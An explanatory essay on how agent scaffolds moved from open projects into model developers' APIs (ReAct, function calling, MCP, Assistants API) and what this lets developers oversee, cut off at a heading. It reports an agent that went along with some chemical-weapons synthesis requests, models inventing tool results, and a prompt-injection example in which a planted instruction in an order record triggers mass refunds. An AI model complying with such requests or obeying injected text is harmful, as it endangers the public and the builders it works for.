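# How AI Developers Brought Agent Building into Their Own APIs, 2023 to 2025, and What It Let Them See

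## How an agent is built around a language model, and the open projects that spread the method

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and uses tools, usually over several steps, to reach a goal. A tool is any software the system can operate, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. In 2022 and early 2023, researchers and independent programmers worked out how to build agents around models that could only produce text, and they published the method as papers and open code. The companies that train the models then began building the same method into their own products, starting with OpenAI in June 2023. By 2026 some of these companies were running whole agents as a service.

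Most agents involve three parties. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a frontier model and sells access to it. The builder is an outside person or firm that makes an agent using that model. The end user is the person the agent deals with, who may never learn which model it uses. The builder's program sends text to the model developer's servers and receives text back through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. This traffic is all the model developer sees of the agent if the builder writes everything else, but the developer may see more if it supplies more of the agent. The history of how agents are built is therefore relevant to the oversight of AI.

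### What the scaffold adds to the model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a web page or charge a card. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, May 2022) says such a model lacks current information (such as an exchange rate or today's date), private information (such as a company's client list) and dependable calculation. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, got every two-digit addition right but only about a quarter of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. The paper's own system used a model only to pick the numbers and the operation out of the question, then passed them to an ordinary calculator. It scored 100% on additions of up to nine digits, although its training had covered only single digits.

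The code around the model that makes this possible is called the scaffold (model developers often say "harness"). Its core is the agent loop, in which the model proposes an action, the code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model stops. A scaffold also needs a set of tools to run and some form of memory, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The simplest memory is to send the whole history again each time. Longer tasks need files or a database from which the scaffold can fetch relevant information. The scaffold also needs a stopping rule, because otherwise the loop could run indefinitely.

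Suppose a developer has built a customer-service agent for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for their money back. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and emails the customer.

| Model request | What the scaffold newly sends | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, list of tools, the customer's message | A call to look up the order |
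| 2 | The order record | A call to check the refund policy |
| 3 | The text of the policy | A call to issue the refund |
| 4 | Confirmation of the payment | A call to email the customer |
| 5 | Confirmation that the email went out | A closing message, with no call |

That makes four tool calls and five model requests, because the fifth request returns a message that the task is finished rather than another tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. On the third request, the model returns only a call, and the builder's code reads it and moves the money. The requests, calls and results of one run together form a session.

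A builder could also program these four steps in a fixed order and use the model only to draft the email. Harrison Chase, who created the open library LangChain, distinguishes agents from other applications by who or what decides the next step. *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture* (Chase, 2023) ranks applications from a single model call to fixed chains of calls, then "state machines", where the programmer lists the permitted transitions. Agents rank highest because the model alone determines the next step. The refund system counts as an agent because the model may read the policy, find that the return window has closed, and write an apology instead.

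### From MRKL to AutoGPT

MRKL stands for "Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language". In this design a small neural network, the router, sends each question to the "expert" module that suits it, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, and falls back on the large language model when none fits. Karpas and colleagues worked at AI21 Labs, which trains its own models, so the idea did not come purely from outsiders. They also identified early on that it is hard to get the exact arguments a calculator needs out of loosely worded language, a problem everyone would later face. When they trained their system on sums written in digits and tested it on sums written in words, accuracy fell to 16%. To address this, they trained the router separately for each module.

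ReAct, which followed in October 2022, needed no router and, in its basic form, no training. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) start from the standard picture of an agent. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which contains every observation and action so far, and it picks its next action from a set A according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). ReAct enlarges the set of actions to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything one can write in language. An action âₜ drawn from L is called a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and later steps can build on it. The result is a transcript in which the model writes the thoughts and actions and the environment supplies the observations.

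To get this behaviour, researchers from Princeton and Google put a few worked examples in the prompt of an unmodified Google model, PaLM-540B. They wrote six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages. The model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. A run ended when the model gave its answer or reached the limit of seven steps.

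ReAct's results were uneven. It got 27.4% of answers exactly right on HotpotQA, slightly less than the 29.4% for a prompt that had the model reason without tools. It did better than that prompt on fact-checking, with 60.9% against 56.3%. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and handling household objects, its best prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. It completed 40% of purchases correctly on a simulated shopping site, compared with about 60% for human experts.

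*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for these gains, finding that neither the interleaving of thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounts for the performance. The worked examples closely resembled the test problems, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms disturbed the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan well. It matters less for ReAct as a simple way to connect any text model to any tool, which is the use that spread.

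LangChain did much to spread the method. At meetups in the late summer of 2022, Chase noticed that people kept writing the same code around language models. He turned the common parts into a side project, which he built and launched between 16 and 25 October, according to Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain* (2023). In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that it began as a single package of perhaps 800 lines. ReAct-style agents followed within a month or two. The library offered prompt templates, parsers for model output, several kinds of memory, and a component that Latent Space described as "basically the while loop". It worked with models from several companies, so developers could change supplier without rewriting their agents.

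Some of what LangChain did at that stage made up for gaps in the model developers' own products. OpenAI had no chat API until March 2023. Before then, programmers who wanted a bot to remember a conversation had to join the earlier messages into one long prompt, and LangChain did this for them. The chat API made that largely unnecessary. It also cost a tenth as much as GPT-3, and the writer Matt Webb pointed out that this made running a model in a loop far more affordable, in a post shared by Willison (2023).

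Two projects from the last days of that month made agents famous. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who did not consider himself a software developer, shared a "task-driven autonomous agent" on 28 March and then cut it down to a 140-line script, BabyAGI. The README of *babyagi* (Nakajima, 2023) explains that the script runs an infinite loop. It takes the first task from a list, has an OpenAI model complete it, stores the result in a database, and then asks the model to write new tasks and reorder the list based on the objective. The script had no stopping rule, and its first version had no outside tools. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, notes that it did not execute its own responses, but that other programmers, some of them at LangChain, soon produced versions that acted on the internet.

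AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded on 30 March, could act from the start. *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces its prompt, which listed twenty commands the model could use, including a Google search, writing to a file, running a Python program, sending a tweet, starting another agent and "task_complete", which ended the run. The prompt also included a warning that the model's short-term memory held about 4,000 words and an instruction to save anything important to files. By 21 April AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. Chase thinks AutoGPT kept the architecture of ReAct and LangChain and added more tools, longer-lasting memory and bigger tasks.

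### One scaffold, step by step

The whole mechanism fits in a few dozen lines of Python. On 17 March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison published a version that he had written from scratch, without LangChain. Willison, in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, gives the full code, which works like this:

1. **Instructions.** The prompt tells the model that it runs in a loop of Thought, Action, PAUSE and Observation. It lists three actions (a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a search of Willison's blog) with an example of each, and includes a short sample session about the capital of France.
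2. **The action, as text.** Asked for fifteen times twenty-five, the model writes a thought, then the line "Action: calculate: 15 * 25", then the word PAUSE.
3. **The parser.** The code splits the reply into lines and tests each one against a pattern: the word "Action", a colon, a single word, another colon, and then anything at all. It keeps the first line that fits.
4. **Execution.** The code looks up the single word in a table of three functions, runs the matching one on the rest of the line, and gets 375.
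5. **The result, pasted back.** The code adds "Observation: 375" to the conversation as though the user had typed it, and sends the entire conversation to the model again.
6. **Stopping.** When a reply contains no action line, the loop ends. It also ends after five turns, whatever has happened.

OpenAI's API handled this as an ordinary chat. The "action" was a line of prose that only Willison's code treated as a command. The refund agent would fit this scaffold with four new functions in the table and four new entries in the prompt, but it would need all five of the allowed turns. If the first order lookup came back empty and the model had to repeat it, the email to the customer would go out on turn five, and the loop would end before the model could confirm that it had finished.

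### Where it broke

Formatting errors were the most common problem. If the model names a tool that does not exist, Willison's program crashes. It is arguably worse if the model makes the smaller mistake of leaving out the second colon. The line then no longer fits the pattern, so the code finds no action and the loop ends exactly as it would after a finished job. In the shop, the customer would get no refund and nobody would see an error. Willison described the code as not very robust, and bigger projects had the same weakness. AutoGPT required replies in JSON, a strict data format, and Weng observed that a lot of its code dealt with parsing them. A builder posting on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Langchain: Script fails sometimes*, reported that an agent for song queries failed about half the time. In the failure the builder quoted, which came from a file in a folder named "mrkl", the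 model had said in plain English that it was done but left out the label the parser required.

A prompt-based scaffold also puts the model's words and the tools' results into one stream of text, separated only by labels. In one of Willison's sample runs, the model was asked whether he had been to Madagascar. It searched his blog and got back a post in which he mentioned adding a museum in Antananarivo to a website. The model then wrote its own "Observation" that he had visited the museum, and answered yes. The answer may well be right, but the format reserves that label for results from outside the model, and the code could not enforce this. A refund agent with the same fault could write its own confirmation that a payment had been made.

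Other failures involved judgement. Yao and colleagues went through 50 of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA by hand and classed 47% as reasoning errors, including frequent cases in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed from searches that returned nothing useful. With a paid API, these loops cost money. Nakajima warns about high usage in his README, and the prompt for AutoGPT includes the reminder that "Every command has a cost". In April 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these systems, though he could easily imagine situations in which the systems would be hard to control.

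The size of the context, the text a model can process at once, also limited agents. Every result the scaffold pastes back takes up room in it, and Yao and colleagues found that for complicated tasks even the worked examples could overflow it.

What an agent can do also depends on its tools. Willison's calculator passes whatever the model writes to Python's "eval" function, which can run much more than arithmetic. AutoGPT included code execution among its regular commands. In a 2023 experiment that Weng recounts, Boiko and colleagues gave an agent access to the web and technical documentation and asked it to synthesise known chemical weapons. It went along with 4 of 11 requests. It refused two based on the prompt alone and the other five after a web search. An agent's behaviour can depend on what it reads while working, and checking only the opening request would have revealed little about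 how those sessions ended.

By November 2023 Chase considered agents of this kind too unreliable for serious applications. Most of the useful "autonomous agents" he knew of were chains or state machines, with the order of steps fixed in code. He has since said, in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, that AutoGPT had the right idea but that neither the models nor the scaffolds were good enough at the time. That seems a fair reading of the failures above. Builders could keep patching their parsers, but only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 to produce a cleaner format.

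### The layers that moved, and an argument about oversight

The model developers took over the scaffold piece by piece:

- **June 2023: function calling.** OpenAI trained its models to return tool calls in a structured format, which Willison (2023) recognised the same day as the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out. This replaced the formatting instructions and much of the parser.
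- **November 2023: the Assistants API.** OpenAI began to store the conversation and to run some tools itself, over the objection from Chase that builders should keep control of this part. Here the memory moved, along with a share of the tools.
- **2025: agent SDKs.** Model developers published their own code libraries for the agent loop, which normally run on the builder's machines.
- **2026: hosted agents.** Model developers began to run the loop as a service.

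One can read this history as good news for safety. A company that supplies more of the agent ought to see more of what the agent does, and be better placed to catch misuse. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises. What follows is a reconstruction, and no company has to be committed to it in this form:

1. Agent building moved from outside builders to the model developers.
2. The parts that moved show the model developers things they could not see before.
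3. The model developers keep what they are shown, and examine it.
4. Their safety frameworks, the published policies on which severe risks they test for and what safeguards they then require, act on what they find.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the move widened oversight of agents.

The conclusion depends on every premise, and each is open to doubt. Builders could still write their own loops. A company can promise not to keep a customer's data. A framework concerned with catastrophic risks may not cover a wrongly issued refund, even if the records show it clearly.

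The second premise is less obvious than it looks. If the shop had built its agent in March 2023 on Willison's pattern, the order record, the refund policy and the payment confirmation would still have passed through OpenAI's servers, because the scaffold pasted each of them into the next request. But OpenAI would have had no marking to distinguish a tool call from ordinary prose, no identifier linking the five requests to one customer's complaint, and no way to check that the money had really moved. Any extra visibility that first-party products give model developers has to come from things like these, since the developers were already receiving the text.

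## Function calling: tool use becomes a trained output of the model

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI changed its API so that a model could return a tool call as data, separate from its prose. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one behaviour) to recognise when a request needs a tool and to reply with arguments in the right form. The builder describes each available function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields a piece of JSON must contain and their types. The model then either answers in text or returns a function name and arguments. The builder's code still runs the function and sends back the result. The builder can also require the model to call a particular function.

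OpenAI tried tools in its own chat product before it released function calling. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, published on 23 March 2023, announced tools that let ChatGPT look up current information, run computations and use third-party services. With plugins, OpenAI both ran the model and contacted the outside service. With function calling, builders got access to the trained model and contacted the outside service themselves. Latent Space described the June release as plugins "in API form", and judged that it reduced but did not remove the need for LangChain's output parsers.

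### The refund agent's first call in both formats

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle gives the order number 4817. In the text format of March 2023, the model's first reply would look something like this:

```
Thought: I need the order record before I can decide on a refund.
Action: look_up_order: 4817
PAUSE
```

With function calling, the builder sends a schema for the tool along with the customer's message:

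```
{"name": "look_up_order",
 "description": "Fetch one order from the shop's records",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
                "required": ["order_id"]}}
```

The model's reply, slightly simplified, is then:

```
{"name": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4817"}}
```

This pair of fields has become common. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a study of training models for tool use, the models write calls with the same "name" and "arguments" fields.

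The new format deals with the worst failure of the old one, in which a missing colon ended a run as though the job were done. The call now arrives in its own field. If that field is empty, the model did not attempt a call, and if the arguments are garbled, the builder's code raises a visible error. Results also go back in a separate type of message, so the code can tell a real order record from one the model made up.

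Willison is right that the feature resembles a fine-tuned ReAct in its loop, which works as before, but the "Thought" line has gone from the example above. OpenAI trained the model to produce ReAct's actions but not the reasoning between them. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of systems that combine reasoning with document search, points out that function calling often skips these explicit reasoning steps.

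A well-formed call also doesn't protect the model from malicious text in the tool's output. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned of a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted text from a tool contained instructions for the model to take unintended actions. Willison recognised this as the attack usually called prompt injection, a term OpenAI did not use. In the shop, the order record might include a gift message in which the customer had typed an instruction to refund every order on the account, and the resulting calls would still fit the schema.

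OpenAI advised builders to take information only from trusted tools, and to ask the user for confirmation before any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. User confirmation suits an assistant that acts for its user, but it does little for the refund agent, whose user stands to gain from the refund, so the shop would need an employee to approve the payment.

### Several calls at once, and calls that always fit

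At its first developer conference, on 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced the ability to call several functions at once (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, 2023). The refund agent could then request the order record and the refund policy together, which would cut its model requests from five to four. It should still request the refund and the email separately, because the email should depend on whether the payment went through. Models differ in how readily they combine calls. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o would make several calls at a time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to make one per step.

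Other model developers followed. Google offered function calling when it opened its Gemini API in December 2023, and Anthropic made its version, which it calls tool use, generally available in May 2024.

Function calling did not guarantee that a call would match its schema. OpenAI had added a "JSON mode" at the November conference, but Willison (2024) observed that neither feature was certain to produce valid JSON, although in his experience both usually did. Builders therefore checked each reply and retried if it was invalid. OpenAI released Structured Outputs on 6 August 2024 to address the problem. Builders turn it on by adding "strict: true" to a function's definition.

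OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes two separate measures. One was more training, so that a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, understood complicated schemas better. The other was constrained decoding, which acts on the model's output while the model is producing it. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Normally it may pick any of them, including a stray bracket that ruins the JSON. Constrained decoding removes the invalid choices in three steps:

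1. OpenAI's servers convert the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and store the result for reuse.
2. After every token, the software that runs the model works out from the grammar which tokens may come next. Call this set V.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. If the model gave token t the probability p(t), the system now samples t with probability p(t) / Σp(u), where the sum runs over all tokens u in V.

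OpenAI's example is a schema with a single field called "value", which must hold a number. An opening brace is valid at the start of the output, but once the model has written the brace and the first letters of the field name, a second brace would be invalid, so its probability drops to zero. The set of permitted tokens changes at every step, so the system has to check the grammar throughout. OpenAI chose context-free grammars over the simpler finite state machines that other tools often use because finite state machines cannot in general express recursive structures, such as lists nested to any depth. The first time a builder uses a schema, there is a delay, typically under ten seconds but up to a minute for a complex schema.

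On OpenAI's own tests of complex schemas, the new model scored 100% with Structured Outputs, while gpt-4-0613, the model that had introduced function calling, scored less than 40%. Most of that gap came from training, since the new model scored 93% without the constraint Structured Outputs places on its output. The last seven points still matter to builders, because an agent that makes dozens of calls with a 7% failure rate will probably have at least one fail.

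Open tools had used the method first, and OpenAI credited several libraries, including Outlines, Jsonformer and Guidance. Willison noted that Jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, could already give such guarantees for models with published weights. These tools intervene in the choice of each token, which outside builders cannot do with a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore had to provide the constraint for those models itself.

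The guarantee covers only the form of the call. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still put wrong values in the fields. A refund of £400 for a £40 kettle can still fit the schema, and a schema that requires an order number may lead a model to supply one that the customer never gave. The output can also stop early at a length limit. If the model refuses an unsafe request, the API returns the refusal in a separate field. At launch the feature did not work with parallel calls.

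### Native calling against prompting

Function calling is optional. Builders can still describe the tools in the prompt and parse the reply, and some prefer to. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), which tests agents that examine software projects, used both methods and described function calling as vendor-specific and "less transparent". The plain-text method works with any API and leaves the whole interaction readable.

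*τ-bench* (2024), whose first author, Shunyu Yao, had also led the work on ReAct, tests agents on simulated retail and airline customers. With the best models of the day, native calling was consistently more accurate than text formats. Writing out a thought before each action helped the text agents, but giving the native agents a "think" function did not help them, perhaps because most of the models had no training in using one. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed a little over 60% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks.

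A year later, the difference between native calling and prompting depended on the model and the number of tools. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 250 tasks that involved real tools, such as map searches and file operations. For ten of the models, it compared native calling with a prompt that listed the tools and asked for calls in JSON. When each task came with only the tools it needed, nine of the ten scored about the same either way. GPT-5, for example, scored 68.1% natively and 68.3% by prompt. The exception was Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 62.3% natively and 35.6% by prompt. With more than 220 tools available, its prompted score fell to 15.1%, while its native score barely changed, at 62.4%. Most of the other models that could be compared with that many tools also did worse when prompted.

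They attribute Claude's collapse to a prompt template that differed from the one used in its training. The model hallucinated in more than 70% of cases, often inventing the tools' responses despite instructions not to. Willison's agent made the same error when it wrote its own "Observation" about Madagascar. If they are right, native training makes a model better at its own developer's format but can make it worse at others. That would give builders who use such a model a practical reason to adopt the first-party layer.

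Other studies reached the opposite result. *Natural Language Tools* (2025), by Johnson and colleagues, replaced structured calls with a plain list on which the model writes YES or NO beside each tool. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026), by Somma, Plante and Premji, repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 62.3% with the list and 47.4% with structured calls, and the list produced 51 errors, compared with 755 for structured calls.

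These averages may be misleading because two models account for 627 of the 755 errors, and one of them, Mistral 7B, has no native tool calling. The tools also took no arguments, so the test didn't cover filling in arguments, which is what schemas are for. Among the stronger models, GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points from the list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.7 points on incomplete data.

Claude Sonnet 4's result is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier findings, since it gained 43.1 points from the list after doing so badly with prompted calls in MCPVerse. This may be because Somma and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it selected exactly the right set of tools in a single turn. A model that tends to call one tool and wait for the result would fail that test whenever the set contained more than one tool, though it might do the job well in a real loop.

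The usual measure of this skill is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain that it converts each call into a syntax tree, which represents the call's structure, and checks the tree. This method extends easily to thousands of functions. They found that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls but still had difficulty with memory, decisions in changing circumstances and long tasks.

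By 2026 researchers were comparing JSON calls with calls written as code. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 items from the leaderboard's fourth version. In one condition the models made native JSON calls. In the other they wrote a short Python script that called the same functions, and the agent loop ran it. Eleven of the 14 did at least as well with code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with code, while the five Anthropic models gained 0 to 6.5 points. The other three, all older OpenAI models, did far worse with code because they wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed their scripts. They pulled the average for code down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for JSON.

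Code has its clearest advantage over JSON when a task needs many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when the task needed up to 70 at a time but failed completely at 100, while its scripts still made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have this problem with JSON. The functions in this test only echoed their arguments, so the test measured whether models write correct calls, not whether they finish real jobs.

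JSON calls are still the dominant form in deployed systems, according to Patel and colleagues, but the newest models no longer need them for accuracy. Native calling seems to have worked better early on because models had been trained on it, and the newest models have also been trained to write code.

### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling let models request tools, but each builder still had to write the schema and connecting code for every outside service. Anthropic proposed a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* dates to November 2024. A company that runs a service can provide an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of the service's tools with their schemas. The agent's scaffold contains an MCP client, which fetches the list from the server and later sends it calls.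 A courier company could publish one server for tracking parcels, and any shop's agent could use it, whatever model the agent ran on.

The evaluation code that Lei and colleagues printed shows that MCP changes the agent loop very little. Their program connects to each server, collects its tools and then runs the usual loop, carrying out each call itself. The model plays no part in the connection and receives an MCP tool in the same form as any other function. The scale does change, however. The 65 servers in MCPVerse offered 552 tools, and their schemas alone took up more than 147,000 tokens, more than many of the tested models could accept.

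Function calling had brought an open pattern into a company's product, whereas MCP started at a model developer and spread to others, including its competitors. In *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, Soria Parra (2025), the project's lead maintainer, reported that after one year MCP had 10,000 active servers, more than 97 million monthly downloads of its code libraries, and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so the download figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP. The support from rival products is better evidence that it had become a shared standard.

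On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit home of many open-source projects. The founding contributors were Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Block, a payments company, contributed an open-source agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents written instructions. The foundation has since announced 97 new members and a board chair, David Nalley. Anthropic therefore no longer owns the standard that many agents use to reach their tools. Even when it did, traffic between a builder's client and someone else's server did not have to involve Anthropic.

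### Execution stays with the builder

With function calling, the model developer receives the name and schema of every tool the builder offers, the arguments of every call the model makes, and any results the builder sends back. The schemas are in a sense new information, because they describe an agent's abilities in a standard form before it acts. For example, OpenAI could learn from a schema with a refund amount field that a shop's agent can pay out money. At launch, OpenAI's terms for Structured Outputs excluded schemas from zero data retention, the arrangement under which it does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs.

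The function runs on the builder's machines, or on those of a service the builder has chosen, and a call from the model does not prove that the function ran. In June 2023, Willison (2023) shared an example by the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald, who wanted to extract facts from Los Angeles police news releases. McDonald defined a function with those facts as its arguments, collected the arguments the model returned, and did not run the function. To OpenAI, this would have looked like an agent using a tool.

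When the model writes its tool calls as code, the model developer may see even less of what happens. The model returns a script for the builder's machine to run, and the results of individual steps reach the developer only if the script prints them and the builder passes them on.

Even with plain JSON calls, OpenAI receives only the result that the builder's code returns. If the shop's payment provider declines the refund but a bug in the shop's code returns "success", OpenAI receives a valid call, a confirmation, and the text of an email telling the customer that the money is on its way.

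## The Assistants and Responses APIs: the model developer stores the conversation and runs some tools

With function calling, the builder's code had to store the conversation, send all of it back with every request, and run every tool. At its November 2023 developer conference, OpenAI introduced the Assistants API, described in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). The API stored conversations on OpenAI's servers and came with some hosted tools, meaning tools that the model developer runs on its own machines. The builder's code still had to run any other tools.

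OpenAI also launched GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT built on the same capabilities. People could make one mostly without code by writing instructions, uploading files and linking outside services. Chase saw them as a second attempt at an app store, after plugins.

### The parts of the Assistants API

OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* describes the API's four main objects. An assistant was a saved configuration with a model, instructions and up to 128 tools. A thread was a stored conversation, and a message was one entry in it. A run applied an assistant to a thread, calling the model and its tools until the model had answered. OpenAI also kept a list of the steps in each run.

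Most of these parts replaced something that builders had been writing themselves or taking from open libraries:

| Part of the Assistants API | What OpenAI did | What builders had used before |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Saved the instructions and the list of tools | A prompt template and a table of functions |
| Thread and messages | Stored the conversation and trimmed it to fit | A message buffer |
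| Run | Repeated model and tool calls | The agent loop in the scaffold |
| Retrieval, later "file search" | Indexed and searched uploaded files | A vector store |
| Code Interpreter | Ran Python that the model wrote | A code-running tool on the builder's machine |

A message buffer is a list of earlier messages that the builder's own program stores, trims and resends to the model. With a thread, the builder only added the newest message, and OpenAI's software sent the model the history. When necessary, the software shortened the history by dropping the messages it rated least important.

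A vector store is a database for searching by meaning. The builder cuts documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program converts each question the same way and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. With Retrieval, the builder only uploaded the files, and OpenAI split them into chunks, created the embeddings and ran the search.

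Code Interpreter ran the model's Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Builders no longer had to run that code on the same machine as the agent, the way Willison's calculator did.

### The refund as a single run

Suppose the online shop rebuilds its refund agent as an assistant. It uploads its refund policy for file search and defines three functions of its own, to look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. The shop's code puts the complaint about the broken kettle in a new thread as the first message and starts a run.

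1. The run's status is "queued" and then, almost at once, "in_progress". The model reads the thread and calls the function to look up order 4817.
2. The run pauses, with the status "requires_action". OpenAI has no access to the shop's records, so the shop's code runs the function and submits the order record.
3. The run resumes, and the model searches the refund policy. OpenAI runs this search itself, so there is no pause.
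4. The model calls the refund function, and the run pauses again. The shop's code moves the money and submits the confirmation.
5. The model calls the email function, which causes a third pause. The shop's code sends the email and reports that it went out.
6. The model adds a closing message to the thread, and the run's status changes to "completed".

OpenAI ran one of the four tools. The shop ran the other three, including the only one that moves money.

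A paused run expired roughly ten minutes after its creation if the builder had not submitted the results, which was awkward for a shop that wanted an employee to approve each refund. If the shop's code paid the refund but reported it too late, the customer would get the money but no email. The thread was also locked during a run, so if the customer wrote again to ask for a replacement instead, the shop's code had to hold back the message or try to cancel the run. Builders could cap the tokens a run used, which gave them the kind of stopping rule BabyAGI had lacked.

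With this arrangement, unlike in March 2023, OpenAI could use the thread's identifier to link every step to one customer's complaint. It also knew for certain that the policy search had happened and what it had returned, because its own machines had run the search. It still had only the shop's report of the refund.

### Chase's case against a closed design

Three weeks after the launch, Chase argued that OpenAI was betting on one closed design for agents, and that builders needed control over the design of their own. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since LangChain supplied the tools for building agents independently, but his reasons can be checked against the product.

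One was that an assistant left every next step to the model, while most of the useful agents he knew of did not. His examples included Sweep, a coding tool that searched the code, wrote a plan, carried it out, checked the result, and then either submitted the change or went back to planning. A shop that wanted the policy check to come before every refund could only ask for this in the assistant's instructions or build the check into its own refund function.

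He also distinguished "pulling" context, where the model decides what it needs and calls a tool to get it, from "pushing" context, where the builder has ordinary code fetch the information beforehand and put it in the prompt. Chase found that the most reliable agents relied heavily on pushing, while GPTs and, to a lesser extent, the Assistants API encouraged pulling. This is a weaker objection to the API, because the shop could still fetch the order record first and include it in the opening message.

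Chase's complaint about secrecy was stronger. OpenAI did not disclose how it trimmed the history or searched the files, and he expected the product to become "more and more of a black box" as OpenAI added to it. If the search returned the wrong paragraph of the policy and the agent turned down a valid claim, the shop could not examine the search method. The API later gave builders some control, such as letting them keep only a set number of recent messages, but the default method remained OpenAI's own.

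Chase doubted that companies would accept this kind of dependence. A firm that sells a customer-support agent is largely selling the way the agent works, so handing that to a supplier is riskier than renting servers. InfoQ (2023) reported similar worries about lock-in and a concern that OpenAI would use its planned store to absorb outsiders' most promising ideas.

### The case for letting OpenAI run it

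The simplest argument for the Assistants API was that it saved work. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI API*, notes that keeping a full history is hardest when an agent uses tools, because the builder has to insert each tool's output in the right place. Building document search from scratch is also a lot of work for a beginner. In 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Useful Part of OpenAI DevDay is the Assistants API*, one enthusiastic builder thought OpenAI had undersold the product. For this builder, the appeal was that people who programmed mainly in English prompts could set up networks of assistants that worked together and would improve whenever the underlying model did.

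A company that controls both the model and the loop can also tune them together. Chase accepted in 2023 that this put OpenAI in the best position to make agents work. He has since advised builders who write their own scaffolds to keep some parts, such as file editing, close to how the model was trained, according to Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*. Claude 4 Sonnet's performance collapsed when MCPVerse gave it an unfamiliar prompt format, which also suggests that matching the model's training matters. But a builder who knows the format can reproduce it in independent code, so tuning is a stronger reason to copy the developer's conventions than to let the developer run the loop.

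LangChain's own answer was OpenGPTs, an open copy of GPTs and the Assistants API that it launched in November 2023. Until then, OpenAI had mostly been taking over patterns from open projects, and here an open project copied OpenAI. LangChain's *OpenGPTs* (2024) describes three designs that users could choose from:

- an assistant, in which the model decides when to use tools
- a document bot, which always performs exactly one search before it answers
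- a plain chatbot with custom instructions

OpenGPTs kept conversations in a database that the builder controlled, let builders change the search method, and worked with models from several companies. LangChain tried hard to get a model with published weights to run the assistant design reliably but failed, even with Mixtral, which it offered for the two simpler designs instead. Developers could copy the scaffold within weeks, but they still needed a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to run it as an agent that chose its own actions.

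### The Responses API

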